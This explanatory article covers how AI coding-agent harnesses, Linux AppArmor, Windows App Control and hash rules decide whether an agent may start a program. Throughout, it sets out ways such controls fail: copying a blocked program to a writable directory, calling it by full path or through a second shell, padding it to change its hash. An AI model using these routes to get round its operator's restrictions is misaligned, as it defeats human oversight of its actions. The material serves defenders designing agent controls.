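# Identifying what an AI agent runs by name, content or label

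## What is checked when an AI agent starts a program

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act as well as answer. Many agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, have a tool that runs commands on a computer, which they can use to search files, run tests, install packages or delete a directory. People who deploy such agents usually restrict which programs they may start. Each time an agent tries to start a program, software has to decide whether it is one that the restrictions refer to.

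The system can decide whether to let a program run by checking its name or location, its content, or a mark that the system keeps with the file. All three methods are older than AI agents. Administrators have long used them against malware and unlicensed software, and the US standards institute NIST published a guide to them in 2015.

We use one invented example throughout. A computer has a download program at /usr/bin/fetch. The operator lets an agent edit code and run tests there but does not want it to download files from the internet, so the agent may not use fetch.

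The operator can write this down as a denylist, which names what may not run and permits everything else, or as an allowlist, which names what may run and refuses everything else. NIST's *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015) uses the older words blacklist and whitelist, and gives antivirus software as the typical case of a blacklist. If the system fails to recognise fetch, a denylist lets it run, while an allowlist refuses it as it would any unfamiliar program. Either list needs some attribute to recognise programs by. *Executable Denylisting*, an entry in the catalogue of defences published by the US nonprofit MITRE, lists candidates including the file's name, path, hash, publisher and permissions.

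### How much people review

An agent issues many commands, and people look closely at few of them. Claude Code used to ask its user before most commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had also written a standing permission for shell commands. Many of these permissions were very broad, such as permission to run anything through Python.

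A high approval rate could mean that most commands are harmless, so Anthropic ran an experiment. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor, gave them coding work, and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The testers may have been careless because they were not working on their own projects, but that does not easily explain the decline within a session.

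Anthropic let a classifier, an automated check on each action, take the user's place. The classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026), which follows the product's documentation as of 12 November 2026, describes this as the default mode for interactive sessions on every plan. Many commands now run without anyone reading them first. The operator's own rules still apply before the classifier, and an operator who wants fetch never to run relies heavily on those rules recognising it.

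### From request to running code

Linux serves as the example here; Windows and macOS differ in detail.

A language model only produces text. When a task calls for a command, the model outputs a structured request containing a line such as "fetch" followed by a web address. The harness, the software around the model, receives the request and acts on it. Anthropic explains that in Claude Code, the harness first runs any hooks (the operator's own scripts, which can refuse a call) and then checks the permission rules. It checks deny rules first, then rules that make it ask the user, then allow rules. The first matching rule decides, and Anthropic notes that a narrow allow rule cannot make an exception to a broad deny rule.

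For shell commands, the harness compares these rules with the text of the command. Claude Code first splits a compound line into its parts and strips certain wrappers. The comparison happens before anything looks for a file called fetch on the disk. An instruction in the prompt not to use fetch is even weaker. Soldani classes instructions as advisory because they influence what the model attempts, whereas the harness applies a permission rule whatever the model outputs.

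If the rules allow the line, the harness passes it to a shell, a program that interprets command lines. The shell splits the line into words, fills in variables and wildcards, and works out which program the first word refers to. If that word is a bare name, the shell searches a list of directories for a file with that name. In the example, it finds /usr/bin/fetch. The path the shell finds can look different from the text the harness compared with the rules.

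The shell then starts the program through the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and processes. A process is a running program together with its memory and its rights. The request to start a program is a system call named execve, which takes a path, a list of arguments and a list of environment settings. According to Linux man-pages' *execve(2)*, the entry for this call in the Linux reference manual, execve replaces the program inside the process that made the call and doesn't create a new process. A shell therefore normally duplicates itself first, and the duplicate makes the call.

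By convention, the first argument repeats the program's name, but the kernel finds the file through the path argument. David Drysdale, who worked on a variant of execve, showed in LWN's *Kernel development* (2015) that the kernel does not enforce this convention for compiled programs. A test program passed "zero" as the first argument, and the new program received "zero" as its name.

A path is the name a process uses to reach a file. Linux man-pages' *path_resolution(7)* describes how the kernel follows a path. Since /usr/bin/fetch begins with a slash, the kernel starts at the root directory of the calling process, looks up usr there, then bin inside usr, then fetch inside bin. At each directory, it checks whether the process has permission to search. A path without the leading slash starts from the process's current directory instead, so the same path can refer to different files for different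 processes.

The path lookup ends at an inode, the file system's record of the file. According to the Linux man page *inode(7)*, an inode contains a number unique within that file system, the owner, the size, the permission bits, several timestamps and a count of hard links. It does not contain the file's name, which is stored in a directory.

One file can therefore have several names. A hard link is another directory entry for the same inode. Linux man-pages' *symlink(7)* describes it as "indistinguishable from the original file", and neither name has priority over the other. A symbolic link is a separate small file that contains a path, which the kernel then follows. The kernel follows at most 40 symbolic links when resolving one path. If an administrator gives fetch a hard link and a symbolic link, three paths lead to the same inode. The same path can also lead to different files at different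 times. When someone mounts a file system (attaches it at a directory), that directory's path leads to the newly attached files instead of the old ones, even though the old ones haven't changed.

After finding the inode, the kernel checks the ordinary permissions. The user must have permission to execute the file, and the file system must not be set to forbid execution. The kernel opens the file, records its path and reads its first bytes (128 in the kernels that Drysdale's article covers).

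The kernel then calls the active Linux security module, a part of the kernel that it consults at fixed points and that can refuse to start the program. This is the execution check that matters most for this subject. The best-known modules are AppArmor and SELinux. LWN's *The AppArmor debate begins* (2006) explains that AppArmor writes its policies in terms of paths, while SELinux attaches labels to files and bases its decisions on them.

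The kernel tries its format handlers only after this check, one after another, until one can load the file. If the file is a script, its first line names an interpreter, a program that carries out the script's instructions, and the kernel repeats the procedure for the interpreter. Compiled programs usually load shared libraries as well.

When a program starts, Linux reads only the file's header, then fetches the rest as the running program reaches it. A comment in the kernel source, dated December 1991, records the change to this method. The kernel may therefore have read very little of the program at the time of the check. A rule that depends on the whole content needs either an extra step that reads every byte or a stored result from an earlier reading.

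A successful execve never returns, because the new program replaces the one that called it. If the kernel refuses the call, execve normally returns an error code to the caller, according to the Linux man-pages. The shell turns the code into a message such as "Permission denied", and the harness passes the message to the model, which can take it into account in its next request.

### Where a rule can sit

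A rule in the harness has the most context to work with, including the conversation, the user's instructions and the full command line with the web address that fetch was supposed to contact. But it has the least information about the file, and does not have its inode. The harness also receives only the requests that the model makes. If the agent runs a test script with permission and the script starts fetch, the script calls the kernel directly and the harness receives no second request. Anthropic accordingly says that a deny rule for shell commands covers the usual form of a command and "isn't a security boundary around the program".

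A user-space service, which is a program that runs continuously in the background outside the kernel, can also apply a rule. When a process tries to open a file for execution on Linux, the kernel can pause the attempt, give the service access to the file, identify the process, and wait for the service to allow or deny the request. The service can compute a hash of the file's content or look the file up in a database of installed software. It has no access to the agent's conversation unless someone builds a connection for that purpose.

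A kernel rule applies during execve, whichever program makes the call. At that point, the kernel has the path, the inode, the stored label and the rights of the requesting process. MITRE describes this type of denylisting, in which the enforcing program intercepts the system calls that start a process, and gives Windows Defender Application Control as an example.

Agent products combine the levels. Lecture slides from UT Austin show that Codex and Claude Code both pair approval rules in the harness with a sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system enforces on whatever the command does. The kernel applies Claude Code's sandbox to shell commands and all the processes they start, according to guidance from the University of Vermont. This sandbox restricts which files and network addresses a command can reach, so it can stop a download without identifying fetch. However, it does not support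 native Windows, and Soldani lists several things that run outside it, including hooks and local tool servers.

### Path, hash and label under three operations

Once the system has found the file, it can recognise it by any of three attributes. The first is its path. The second is its hash, a short fixed-length value computed from the file's bytes. The widely used SHA-256 method produces a 256-bit hash whatever the file's size. Identical files have the same hash regardless of name or location, and in practice any change to the bytes changes the hash.

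The remaining attribute is the label, a security mark that the system's policy refers to. SELinux keeps it in an extended attribute, which Linux man-pages' *xattr(7)* defines as a name-value pair permanently associated with a file. Extended attributes are separate from the file's content, so changing the label doesn't change the hash. Anyone with permission to write to a file can also set its ordinary user attributes, but the active security module's policy determines who can write its security attributes.

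Three simple operations on /usr/bin/fetch show how independent the attributes are. Padding here means adding bytes that change the program's hash but not its behavior.

| Operation | Path | Hash | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename the file | Changes | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Copy it to a new file | The copy has a new path | The copy has the same hash | The copy gets a label of its own, which depends on policy |
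| Pad it in place | Stays the same | Changes | Stays the same |

The label column follows SELinux, and Red Hat's *Maintaining SELinux Labels* shows what happens to a file's label when the file is moved or copied. A file created in a user's home directory received the label for home files. It kept that label when moved to the web server's directory, so by default the web server could not read it. A copy made in that directory received the label for web content. Red Hat advises administrators to copy files rather than move them, so that the label suits the new location.

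Copying is the only entry in the table without a fixed answer. Red Hat's *Working With SELinux* explains that, by default, the copy's label depends on the type of the target directory and on the domain, or label, of the process that makes the copy. The person copying can ask to keep the original label, but the policy can block this. A copy of fetch might therefore have the same label as the original or a different one.

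Padding a file in place doesn't change its label, because the label belongs to the inode, which stays the same. In a more drastic example from Red Hat, an administrator overwrites a file in /etc with the content of a temporary file, and the file keeps its old label.

The operations also require different permissions. Renaming a file requires write permission for its directory, and padding it requires write permission for the file itself. On a normal Linux installation, only the administrator has these permissions in /usr/bin, so an agent running under an ordinary user's account cannot rename or pad fetch there. To copy fetch, the agent needs only permission to read it and a directory where it can write the copy.

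## Identity by name: command text and file paths

An operator can try to recognise fetch by the text of the command or by the file's path. The model writes the command, and the harness checks its text against a set of rules. The kernel can work out the path exactly after it has found the file. Coding agents' own rules mostly use the text, while AppArmor and some Windows rules use the path.

### How coding agents match command text

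To block fetch in Claude Code, the operator writes the deny rule `fetch *`. The asterisk stands for any text, and Anthropic explains that the text before it must appear in the command exactly as written. This includes the space, so `ls *` doesn't match `lsof`, a different program, but `ls*` does.

Claude Code applies allow rules more narrowly than deny rules. A line with several commands runs without a prompt only if every command is allowed, whereas one denied command stops the whole line, even from inside a loop or a nested shell expression. A deny rule also matches a command that has variable settings in front of it, but an allow rule does so only for a few variables that Anthropic considers safe.

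Codex matches commands to rules word by word. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, each rule gives the opening words of a command, in order, and a decision on running it outside the Codex sandbox. OpenAI's example is a rule for "gh pr view", which displays a proposed code change on GitHub. The rule doesn't match if an option comes between "pr" and "view". To catch such mismatches, the operator can attach sample commands to a rule, which Codex tests when it loads the rule.

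Codex splits a shell line into separate commands only if the line consists of plain words joined by simple operators. If the line contains a variable, a wildcard, a redirection or a loop, Codex treats it as one call to the shell, and rules for the individual parts no longer apply. OpenAI calls this conservative, which is true for allow rules, because permission for one part can't carry over to the rest. But a rule that forbids one part also stops applying, so it needs the sandbox as a backup.

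OpenAI's *codex-execpolicy* describes how the component that evaluates these rules can also match a full path to a bare name. Normally, a command that begins with /usr/bin/git matches only a rule that begins with the same path. An optional setting lets it also match a rule for plain "git", and the operator can list the paths allowed to match this way. With such a list, a program called git in any other directory can't use the permission by giving its own full path.

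Google's Gemini CLI and the code editors VS Code and Zed also match text. Google's *Policy engine* gives every rule a priority number, so an operator can write an exception to a deny rule, which Claude Code doesn't allow. If Gemini CLI needs to ask the user about a command and no user is present, it refuses the command. Zed's *Tool Permissions* describes patterns that ignore capitalisation by default. It also describes a few built-in rules that no setting can override, such as one against deleting the home directory.

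VS Code's terminal rules cannot forbid a command. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* explains that setting a command to "false" only makes the editor ask the user before running it. In sessions that use the Copilot harness, the software may approve read-only or sandboxed commands without asking the user, before it evaluates these rules.

| Product | What it compares | Possible decisions | When several rules match |
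|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Command text, with wildcards | Allow, ask, deny | Deny comes first, then ask, then allow |
| Codex | Opening words of the command | Allow, prompt, forbid | The strictest decision wins |
| Gemini CLI | Start of the text, or a pattern | Allow, ask, deny | The highest priority number wins |
| VS Code | Each command in the line, or a pattern | Approve, ask | Ask wins |
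| Zed | Patterns in the text | Allow, confirm, deny | Deny comes first, then confirm, then allow |

### Why text is the weaker name

Many different command texts can run the same program file. Anthropic acknowledges that a deny rule for a program doesn't match when the command gives the program's full path or passes the program to a second shell. Microsoft describes VS Code's automatic approval as "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary", partly because the parser may miss some of the commands in a line. VS Code also parses zsh and fish commands with a grammar written for bash, although the languages differ.

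Ordinary commands can also fail to match a pattern. Anthropic's example is a rule meant to restrict curl, a common download program, to GitHub addresses. The rule fails to match if an option comes before the address, if the address starts with https instead of http, or if the address is in a variable. A model might write any of these without trying to avoid the rule. Anthropic suggests denying the download programs altogether and giving the agent a separate web tool limited to certain domains. It says the operator should also limit network access in the sandbox if the restriction must hold.

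When a command doesn't match the allow rule meant for it, the user usually gets an unnecessary prompt. When it doesn't match the deny rule meant for it, the outcome depends on the remaining rules and the permission mode, which may let the command run. Text matching is therefore better for listing what may run without a prompt than what must never run. A later section covers the empirical question of how often agents write a command in a form that the intended rule doesn't match.

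Command text has one advantage over a file path because it includes the arguments. "git status" only reports the state of a project, while "git push" sends changes to another computer, but both start the same file. A harness that checks the text can allow the first and refuse the second. It can also explain a refusal. OpenAI recommends that any rule forbidding a command should suggest an alternative, and Gemini CLI can return the operator's own message to the model. An agent that learns of an approved way to finish its task has less reason to look for another.

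The harness can check files more reliably when it has a path to examine. Claude Code's built-in tools for reading and editing files resolve symbolic links before they act. An allow rule for files applies only if both the requested path and the file it leads to match, while a deny rule applies if either does. When the tool opens the file, it confirms that the path still leads to the approved location. These checks cover only Claude Code's own tools and the file commands it recognises in a shell line, so they don't apply to a Python script that opens a file itself.

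### AppArmor's profiles

AppArmor is the default Linux security module on Ubuntu, Debian and Linux Mint, according to the AppArmor project. openSUSE also used it by default until February 2025, then switched to SELinux.

Administrators write AppArmor's rules in profiles, which are readable text files that list what a program may do, including which files it may read, write and execute. According to the AppArmor 5.0 manual, a profile normally has an attachment, a path or path pattern that determines which programs it applies to. If several attachments match the same program, AppArmor chooses the closest match, and if it can't determine one, it refuses to start the program. An attachment can also require the program's file to have an extended attribute with a particular value, so a profile can combine a path with a kind of label.

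In its default "enforce" mode, AppArmor refuses any action that the rules in a program's profile don't allow, returns an error to the program, and logs the refusal. In "complain" mode, it permits actions that the rules don't cover and only logs them. This helps an administrator discover what a program needs, but a profile left in this mode gives little protection.

AppArmor's default refusal applies only to processes that have a profile. According to AppArmor's documentation, a process is unconfined if no profile applied to it when it started, and AppArmor then has no effect on its behaviour. Two otherwise identical processes can therefore have very different rights, depending on which profile, if any, AppArmor gave them at the start.

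### How the kernel rebuilds the path

AppArmor does not use the path in the form in which the program supplied it. Gruenbacher and Arnold (2007), in *AppArmor Technical Documentation*, describe the steps:

1. The kernel follows the supplied path, including any symbolic links, until it reaches a place in the directory tree.
2. It represents this place by two internal objects, one for the directory entry and one for the mounted file system that contains it.
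3. AppArmor starts from these objects and works upwards through the parent directories to the root, collecting their names.
4. AppArmor compares the resulting absolute path with the rules in the calling process's profile.

The rebuilt path contains no symbolic links and no relative parts. If the agent starts fetch through a symbolic link in its own directory, AppArmor still obtains /usr/bin/fetch. If the agent uses a hard link instead, AppArmor obtains the path of that link. AppArmor obtains exactly one path for each attempt to start a file by name, even if the file has others.

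Johansen (2007), in *AppArmor FAQ*, explains why AppArmor collects the names from the bottom up instead of recording them as the kernel comes down through the directories. If a process uses a path relative to its current directory, the kernel never visits the directories above that one. AppArmor can't rely on names stored from an earlier visit either, because somebody may have renamed a directory since, which changes the path of every file below it. The developers tried keeping a parallel record of all the paths they needed, but it was so hard to keep correct that it caused worse problems.

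The rule therefore depends on the name at the moment of the check. In an example from Gruenbacher and Arnold, one process enters the directory /var/tmp/foo, and another then renames it to /var/tmp/bar. When the first process creates the file baz there, AppArmor checks /var/tmp/bar/baz, although the process never used the name bar. A rename can also happen between the kernel's lookup and AppArmor's check. Johansen argues that this does no harm, since the same rename could have happened just before the lookup.

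The file behind a name can also change. Gruenbacher and Arnold imagine a process with permission to read /etc/shadow, which holds the users' encrypted passwords. An administrator renames this file to /etc/shadow.old and puts an edited copy in its place. The process can now read the new file but not the old one.

An AppArmor rule that allows /usr/bin/git allows whatever file has that path when the agent uses it. AppArmor's developers intend this. Johansen writes that programs look for files under known names and depend on finding the right file there. Kernel developers argued at length between 2006 and 2008 about whether names are a sound basis for security.

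### Execute rules

For most file operations, AppArmor only has to allow or refuse access. When one program starts another, AppArmor must also determine which profile the new program will have. It does this using the execute rule in the calling program's profile that matches the new program's path.

| Rule | Profile of the new program | If AppArmor finds no such profile |
|---|---|---|
| ix | The same profile as the caller | Does not arise |
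| px | The profile attached to the program's path | Refuses to start the program |
| cx | A child profile defined inside the caller's profile | Refuses to start the program |
| pix | The profile attached to the program's path | Uses the caller's profile |
| pux | The profile attached to the program's path | Starts the program unconfined |
| ux | None, so the program is unconfined | Does not arise |

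Capitalised forms such as Px and Ux also remove risky environment settings before the new program starts. Otherwise, the caller could use those settings to influence a program that has more rights than the caller has.

The ux rule needs the most care. Novell's *File Permission Access Modes* recommends it for a restricted program that occasionally needs to do something privileged, such as rebooting the computer. The administrator puts that step in a separate program and uses the ux rule to let that program run unconfined. If an agent's profile has a ux rule for a general-purpose program, AppArmor no longer limits anything the program does or starts.

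### Mount namespaces

A path identifies a particular file only within one arrangement of mounted file systems. Linux can give a group of processes its own arrangement, called a mount namespace. Container software uses this to give each container its own directory tree, so /usr/bin/fetch inside a container may not exist, or may be a different file from /usr/bin/fetch outside it.

A process can also have its own root directory within a namespace, which changes where its absolute paths begin. AppArmor avoids this ambiguity by rebuilding each path up to the root of the namespace. Johansen adds that AppArmor applied the same set of profiles in every namespace. A rule for /usr/bin/fetch then covers whichever file has that path in each namespace.

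It therefore matters who can rearrange the tree, because a process that could mount file systems freely could make an allowed path lead to a different file. In 2007, AppArmor refused all mount requests from confined processes. Creating a namespace required a powerful administrative privilege, which profiles weren't supposed to grant.

According to the 5.0 manual, a profile can now allow particular mounts, specified by file system type, source and destination. A separate rule allows the creation of user namespaces, in which an ordinary user can hold some administrative privileges. A profile for an agent should leave out both kinds of rule unless the work requires them.

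Some files have no path. If someone detaches a file system while a process still has a file on it open, the file may no longer be connected to the process's directory tree. Gruenbacher and Arnold explain that AppArmor can't compute a name for such a file and refuses access to it.

### A profile on the agent and a profile on fetch

The operator in the running example could use AppArmor in two ways. They could attach a profile to the agent's harness that lists the programs the agent may start, or they could leave the agent unconfined and attach a profile to `fetch`.

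Suppose the agent's profile has ix rules for the shell, git, Python and the test tools, but none for fetch. When the agent tries to start /usr/bin/fetch, AppArmor finds no matching execute rule and blocks it. The shell inherits the profile, and so does any test script the shell starts. AppArmor therefore also blocks fetch when a script tries to run it, even though the harness never receives a request for fetch.

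Now suppose the agent copies fetch into its project directory. The profile has no rule for the new path either, so AppArmor refuses the copy too. The same would happen if an administrator renamed fetch in /usr/bin.

The operator might write a profile for fetch that lets it run but gives it no network access. According to the AppArmor manual, an unconfined process starts other programs as if it had a pix rule for everything. When the agent starts /usr/bin/fetch, AppArmor applies the attached profile and the download fails. When the agent starts the copy, no attachment matches the new path, so the copy inherits the agent's unconfined state and can use the network.

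The cases end differently because the agent's profile is an allowlist of programs, while the profile on fetch works like a denylist with one entry. The rules inside the fetch profile still form an allowlist.

A profile on a single program is still useful. Gruenbacher and Arnold describe a network service that an attacker breaks into through a flaw. An administrator always starts the service from the same path, so it always gets its profile, which limits what the attacker can do through it. Nobody in that situation is choosing a path to avoid the profile, whereas an agent with a shell chooses the path of every program it starts.

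The stricter arrangement is also difficult to use with coding agents, which often compile a program and then run it to test it. To allow this, the operator may have to let anything in a build directory run, even though the agent can write to that directory. If the agent copies fetch there, the copy will run because its path matches the rule.

| How the agent starts fetch | Profile on the agent | Profile on fetch, agent unconfined |
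|---|---|---|
| From /usr/bin/fetch | AppArmor refuses | It runs under fetch's profile |
| Through a symbolic link to /usr/bin/fetch | AppArmor refuses | It runs under fetch's profile |
| From a copy in a directory that the agent's profile does not list | AppArmor refuses | The copy runs unconfined |
| From a copy in a build directory with an ix rule | The copy runs under the agent's profile | The copy runs unconfined |

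In the build directory, the name no longer distinguishes fetch from any other program. The ix rule keeps the copy within the agent's profile, so it can do only what the profile allows. That profile usually has to allow network access, because the harness needs it to reach the language model. The operator can use a cx rule to put the shell, and everything it starts, into a child profile without network access. The copy of fetch then runs but can't download anything.

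### Who can write to the allowed places

A path allowlist is reliable only if the agent can't write to the places on the list. Otherwise, the agent can put any program there, and the rule will allow it. The agent must not be able to replace a listed file or add files anywhere under a listed directory. It also must not be able to rename the directories above a listed path, because renaming a directory changes every path inside it.

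The AppArmor project's policy guide similarly warns profile authors not to use px or cx rules, which choose a profile by the program's name, for paths that overlap with writable locations. It adds that a program created in a location without an attachment could get around the policy.

AppArmor helps with this because one profile holds both the write rules and the execute rules, so whoever writes the profile can look for paths that are writable and executable. It also checks operations that give a file a new name. According to Gruenbacher and Arnold, a confined process can rename a file only if it has read and write permission for the old path and write permission for the new one. To create a hard link, it needs a special permission for the new path, and that path may not carry more rights than the old one. If the new path is executable, its execute rule must also be of the same type as the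 old path's. A confined agent therefore can't use a hard link to move a program from a restrictive rule to a more permissive one.

AppArmor has no such rule for copying. It treats a copy as an ordinary read followed by an ordinary write, and nothing connects the new file with the old one. The agent's profile can prevent the copy from running only by denying execution everywhere the agent is allowed to write.

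These checks cover only processes inside the profile. If the agent can ask an unconfined installer to put files into /usr/bin, it can change the contents of that allowed directory without having permission to write there.

### Path rules on Windows

AppLocker is the older of two Windows systems for controlling programs by path. According to Microsoft's *Understanding AppLocker rule condition types*, it can recognise a file by publisher, path or hash. A path rule covers every subdirectory of the given location unless the administrator exempts it, so an administrator who allows a large folder has to know who can write to each folder inside it. Microsoft recommends publisher rules for digitally signed files.

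App Control for Business, formerly Windows Defender Application Control, has FilePath rules that allow programs to run from specified locations. According to Microsoft's *Understand Windows Defender Application Control (WDAC) policy rules and file rules*, these rules have existed since Windows 10 version 1903 and apply only to ordinary programs, not to kernel drivers. When a program is about to run, App Control checks the current permissions on its path. By default, the rule takes effect only if non-administrators cannot write there.

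App Control identifies administrators from a fixed list of built-in accounts and groups. If an organisation creates its own administrator account and that account can write to a path, App Control treats the path as writable by users. The policy's author can turn the check off to deal with such cases.

Microsoft's *App Control Admin Tips & Known Issues* explains that Windows 10, and Windows Server up to version 2022, always treat MSI installer packages as writable by users. On those systems, a path rule for an MSI package works only if the check for user-writable files is turned off.

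Turning the check off makes wildcards riskier. A rule that starts with an asterisk can allow a file name in any location. On Windows 11, asterisks can also appear in the middle of a path. Microsoft gives the example of a pattern for programs in a software management cache that also matches a path in a user's Downloads folder. With the check off, the rule would allow a program at that path. The check would have prevented this because the user can write to the Downloads folder.

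App Control blocks any program that the policy does not approve through a rule or some other means. A copy of fetch in the agent's project folder would therefore fail to run, for the same reason it would fail under the AppArmor profile on the agent. A rule that denies only the original path would not help block the copy.

Microsoft says that FilePath rules, even with the check on, give weaker security guarantees than signer rules, which recognise a program by its digital signature. Path rules rely on access permissions, which can change. Microsoft considers path rules most suitable where most people work without administrator rights.

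The same advice applies to agents. The check confirms that only administrators can write to a folder. It does not cover which account the agent runs under, so an agent running as an administrator can change the programs in a folder that passes the check.

App Control can also identify a program by a name stored inside its file. Many Windows programs contain a resource header, a block of descriptive information that includes the original file name. A FileName rule checks this name by default, so it still matches after someone renames or copies the file. Microsoft rates the rule as less specific than a hash rule but easier to maintain, because an update usually keeps the original name. However, anyone who can edit the file can change the stored name.

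## Identity by content: file hashes

A hash rule identifies a program by the bytes in its file. To block fetch, the operator computes the SHA-256 hash of /usr/bin/fetch, a 64-digit hexadecimal number, and puts it in a deny rule. When the agent tries to start a program, the system hashes the program's file and compares the result with the hash in the rule. The rule matches only if the two hashes are identical.

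Renaming or copying fetch doesn't change its hash, because neither alters the file's bytes. If the agent copies fetch to its project directory, the deny rule still matches, but an AppArmor profile attached to /usr/bin/fetch would not apply to the copy.

A matching hash is very strong evidence that the file is the one the operator hashed. A mismatch reveals almost nothing about what the program does, because changing a single byte produces a hash with no recognisable relation to the old one. A rule with fetch's hash can't distinguish a slightly altered fetch from a text editor, since neither matches.

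### Padding and updates

MITRE also publishes ATT&CK, a catalogue of techniques that attackers use. Its entry *Obfuscated Files or Information* (2020) notes that attackers can pad files to avoid blocklists of hashes. The entry lists about thirty groups and pieces of malware that have used padding, with additions ranging from four bytes, which is enough to change a hash, to hundreds of megabytes. The very large additions are mainly meant to avoid scanning, since some security tools skip very large files.

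Suppose the operator uses either a denylist containing only fetch's hash or an allowlist containing the hashes of approved tools, such as git, but not fetch's.

| Program the agent starts | Denylist with fetch's hash | Allowlist without fetch's hash |
|---|---|---|
| fetch, from any path | Does not run | Does not run |
| A padded copy of fetch | Runs | Does not run |
| A new version of fetch | Runs | Does not run |
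| A new version of git | Runs | Does not run until the operator adds its hash |
| A test program that the agent has just compiled | Runs | Does not run |

Padding gets a program past the denylist but not past the allowlist. Padding an approved program such as git only gets it blocked, because its new hash isn't on the allowlist. Getting fetch past the allowlist would require giving it the same hash as an approved file, and there is no known practical way to do that with SHA-256.

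An ordinary update has the same effect on the denylist as padding. When the package manager installs a new version of fetch, the hash changes and the deny rule stops matching, even though nobody was trying to avoid it. The operator may not notice, because a rule that no longer matches produces no error. An outdated allowlist blocks a program that somebody needs, so people usually find the problem quickly.

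MITRE therefore calls denylists of names, paths or hashes a worthy first line of defence, but says that they need continuous management and that an attacker could still evade them. According to the ATT&CK entry, preventive controls can't easily stop padding because it relies on ordinary system features. An older MITRE ATT&CK page recommends using allowlisting tools such as AppLocker to audit or block padded programs. The two statements are compatible because an allowlist stops a padded file from running even though it doesn't stop anyone from creating one.

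Similarity hashing can recognise altered copies. *Approximate Matching*, by Breitinger, Guttman and colleagues, describes methods for finding digital objects that resemble or contain one another, with uses in security monitoring and forensics. NIST's *Similarity digest* defines a similarity digest as a compressed representation of an object's features that software can compare with other digests made by the same algorithm. Comparing two files' digests can show how closely the files resemble each other, while comparing their SHA-256 hashes only shows whether they are identical.

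A padded copy of fetch would probably still resemble the original closely, but someone has to decide how close a match the rule requires. A low threshold will also match unrelated programs that contain the same library code, while a high one may miss a version of fetch built with another compiler, whose bytes can differ throughout. Similarity would be a poor basis for an allowlist, because a small edit can completely change what a program does while leaving nearly all its bytes the same. It is more useful for flagging suspicious files for a person to check.

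### Which parts of the file count

Santa, an open-source tool that controls which programs may run on macOS, has the simplest kind of hash rule. Its Binary rule uses the SHA-256 hash of the entire file, so any change to the file stops the rule from matching, according to North Pole Security's *Binary Authorization*.

Microsoft's signing system, Authenticode, hashes a Windows program file without the parts that signing changes. The file can contain its own digital signature, which identifies the publisher, and adding that signature would change a hash of every byte. Signify's *Supported File Types*, part of the documentation for a library that verifies these signatures, lists the skipped parts as a four-byte checksum in the header, the pointer to the certificate table, and the certificate table itself, which holds the signature.

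App Control and AppLocker both use the Authenticode hash in their hash rules. Microsoft explains that this hash stays the same when a publisher changes or removes a file's signature, so administrators don't have to revise the rule. App Control can also compute the hash for unsigned files.

The disadvantage is that two files with different bytes can have the same Authenticode hash. Microsoft acknowledges that people can add content to a signed program without breaking its signature, and that some services store information in signed installers this way. Windows doesn't execute the added content directly, but a badly written program might read and trust it because the rest of the file has a valid signature. After attacks dating back to 2013, Microsoft added an optional check that rejects a signature if any padding byte in the certificate table is nonzero.

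Leaving these bytes out helps a denylist slightly. If only the signature area changes, the file's whole-file hash changes, but an Authenticode rule still matches the file. Changes to the program's code alter both hashes.

Some Windows program files don't follow the Authenticode format. For these files, App Control uses the hash of the whole file, which Microsoft calls the flat file hash, and the administrator has to add that hash to the policy. AppLocker can't make a hash rule or a publisher rule for such a file. Microsoft's *Error when you create an AppLocker hash rule for a file* recommends replacing the file with one that complies with the format or, if that isn't possible, using a path rule, which has the weaknesses of identifying files by path.

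### Checking a program page by page

To hash a whole file, the system has to read all of it before the program starts. This is wasteful for large files. The Linux kernel's developers give the example of Android app packages, which contain translations and other resources that a particular device may never use. Operating systems normally load a program in pages, small blocks that are often 4,096 bytes long, and fetch each page when the program needs it. With a separate hash for every page, the system can check each one when fetching it.

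For Windows programs whose signatures include page hashes, App Control validates each page, which avoids loading the whole file into memory. When an administrator scans a program to create a rule, Microsoft's tool writes four hashes into the policy to cover whichever kind App Control needs later: the Authenticode hash and the hash of the first page, each computed with both SHA-256 and the older, weaker SHA-1.

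On macOS, a program's signature contains a data structure called the code directory. Apple explains that it holds hashes of the program's executable pages, resources and metadata. Hashing the code directory itself gives the CDHash, a single short value that identifies the signed code. A changed page no longer matches its hash in the directory, and a change to the directory gives a different CDHash. The separate page hashes let the system check code as each page is loaded into the kernel, according to the documentation of a signing library on Docs.rs.

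Santa can use the CDHash in a rule, but North Pole Security points out that this differs from a Binary rule because macOS verifies a page only when it maps the page into memory. Someone could change a file, and therefore its SHA-256 hash, and the program would still run as long as macOS never mapped the changed pages. Santa considers CDHash rules only for programs that run under Apple's Hardened Runtime, where macOS kills a process whose pages fail the check. This also requires System Integrity Protection, a macOS security feature, to be on.

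A universal binary contains versions of a program for more than one type of processor. Each version has its own signature and code directory, so the file has one SHA-256 hash but several CDHashes. Santa checks for a CDHash rule before a Binary rule and uses the first match, so an allow rule for a program's CDHash takes priority over a block rule for its file's hash.

### The hash tree in fs-verity

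Linux can check files in a similar way with fs-verity, a feature of the ext4, f2fs and btrfs file systems. According to *fs-verity* in the Linux kernel documentation, the file system builds a hash tree, or Merkle tree. It divides the file into blocks and hashes each one, then groups the hashes into new blocks and hashes those, repeating this until only one block remains. The hash of this last block is the root hash.

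A 100 MiB program file is usually divided into 4 KiB blocks. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes long, so 128 hashes fit in a block.

| Step | Blocks hashed | Blocks needed to store the hashes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hash the file's content | 25,600 | 200 |
| 2. Hash the blocks from step 1 | 200 | 2 |
| 3. Hash the blocks from step 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 4. Hash the block from step 3 | 1 | None, because this is the root hash |

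The tree takes up 203 blocks, or 812 KiB, about 0.8% of the file's size. To check one page of the program, the kernel hashes the page and compares the result with the hash stored in the tree. It can then check the tree block that contains this hash, and continue up to the root. That takes at most four hash computations, covering 16 KiB instead of 100 MiB.

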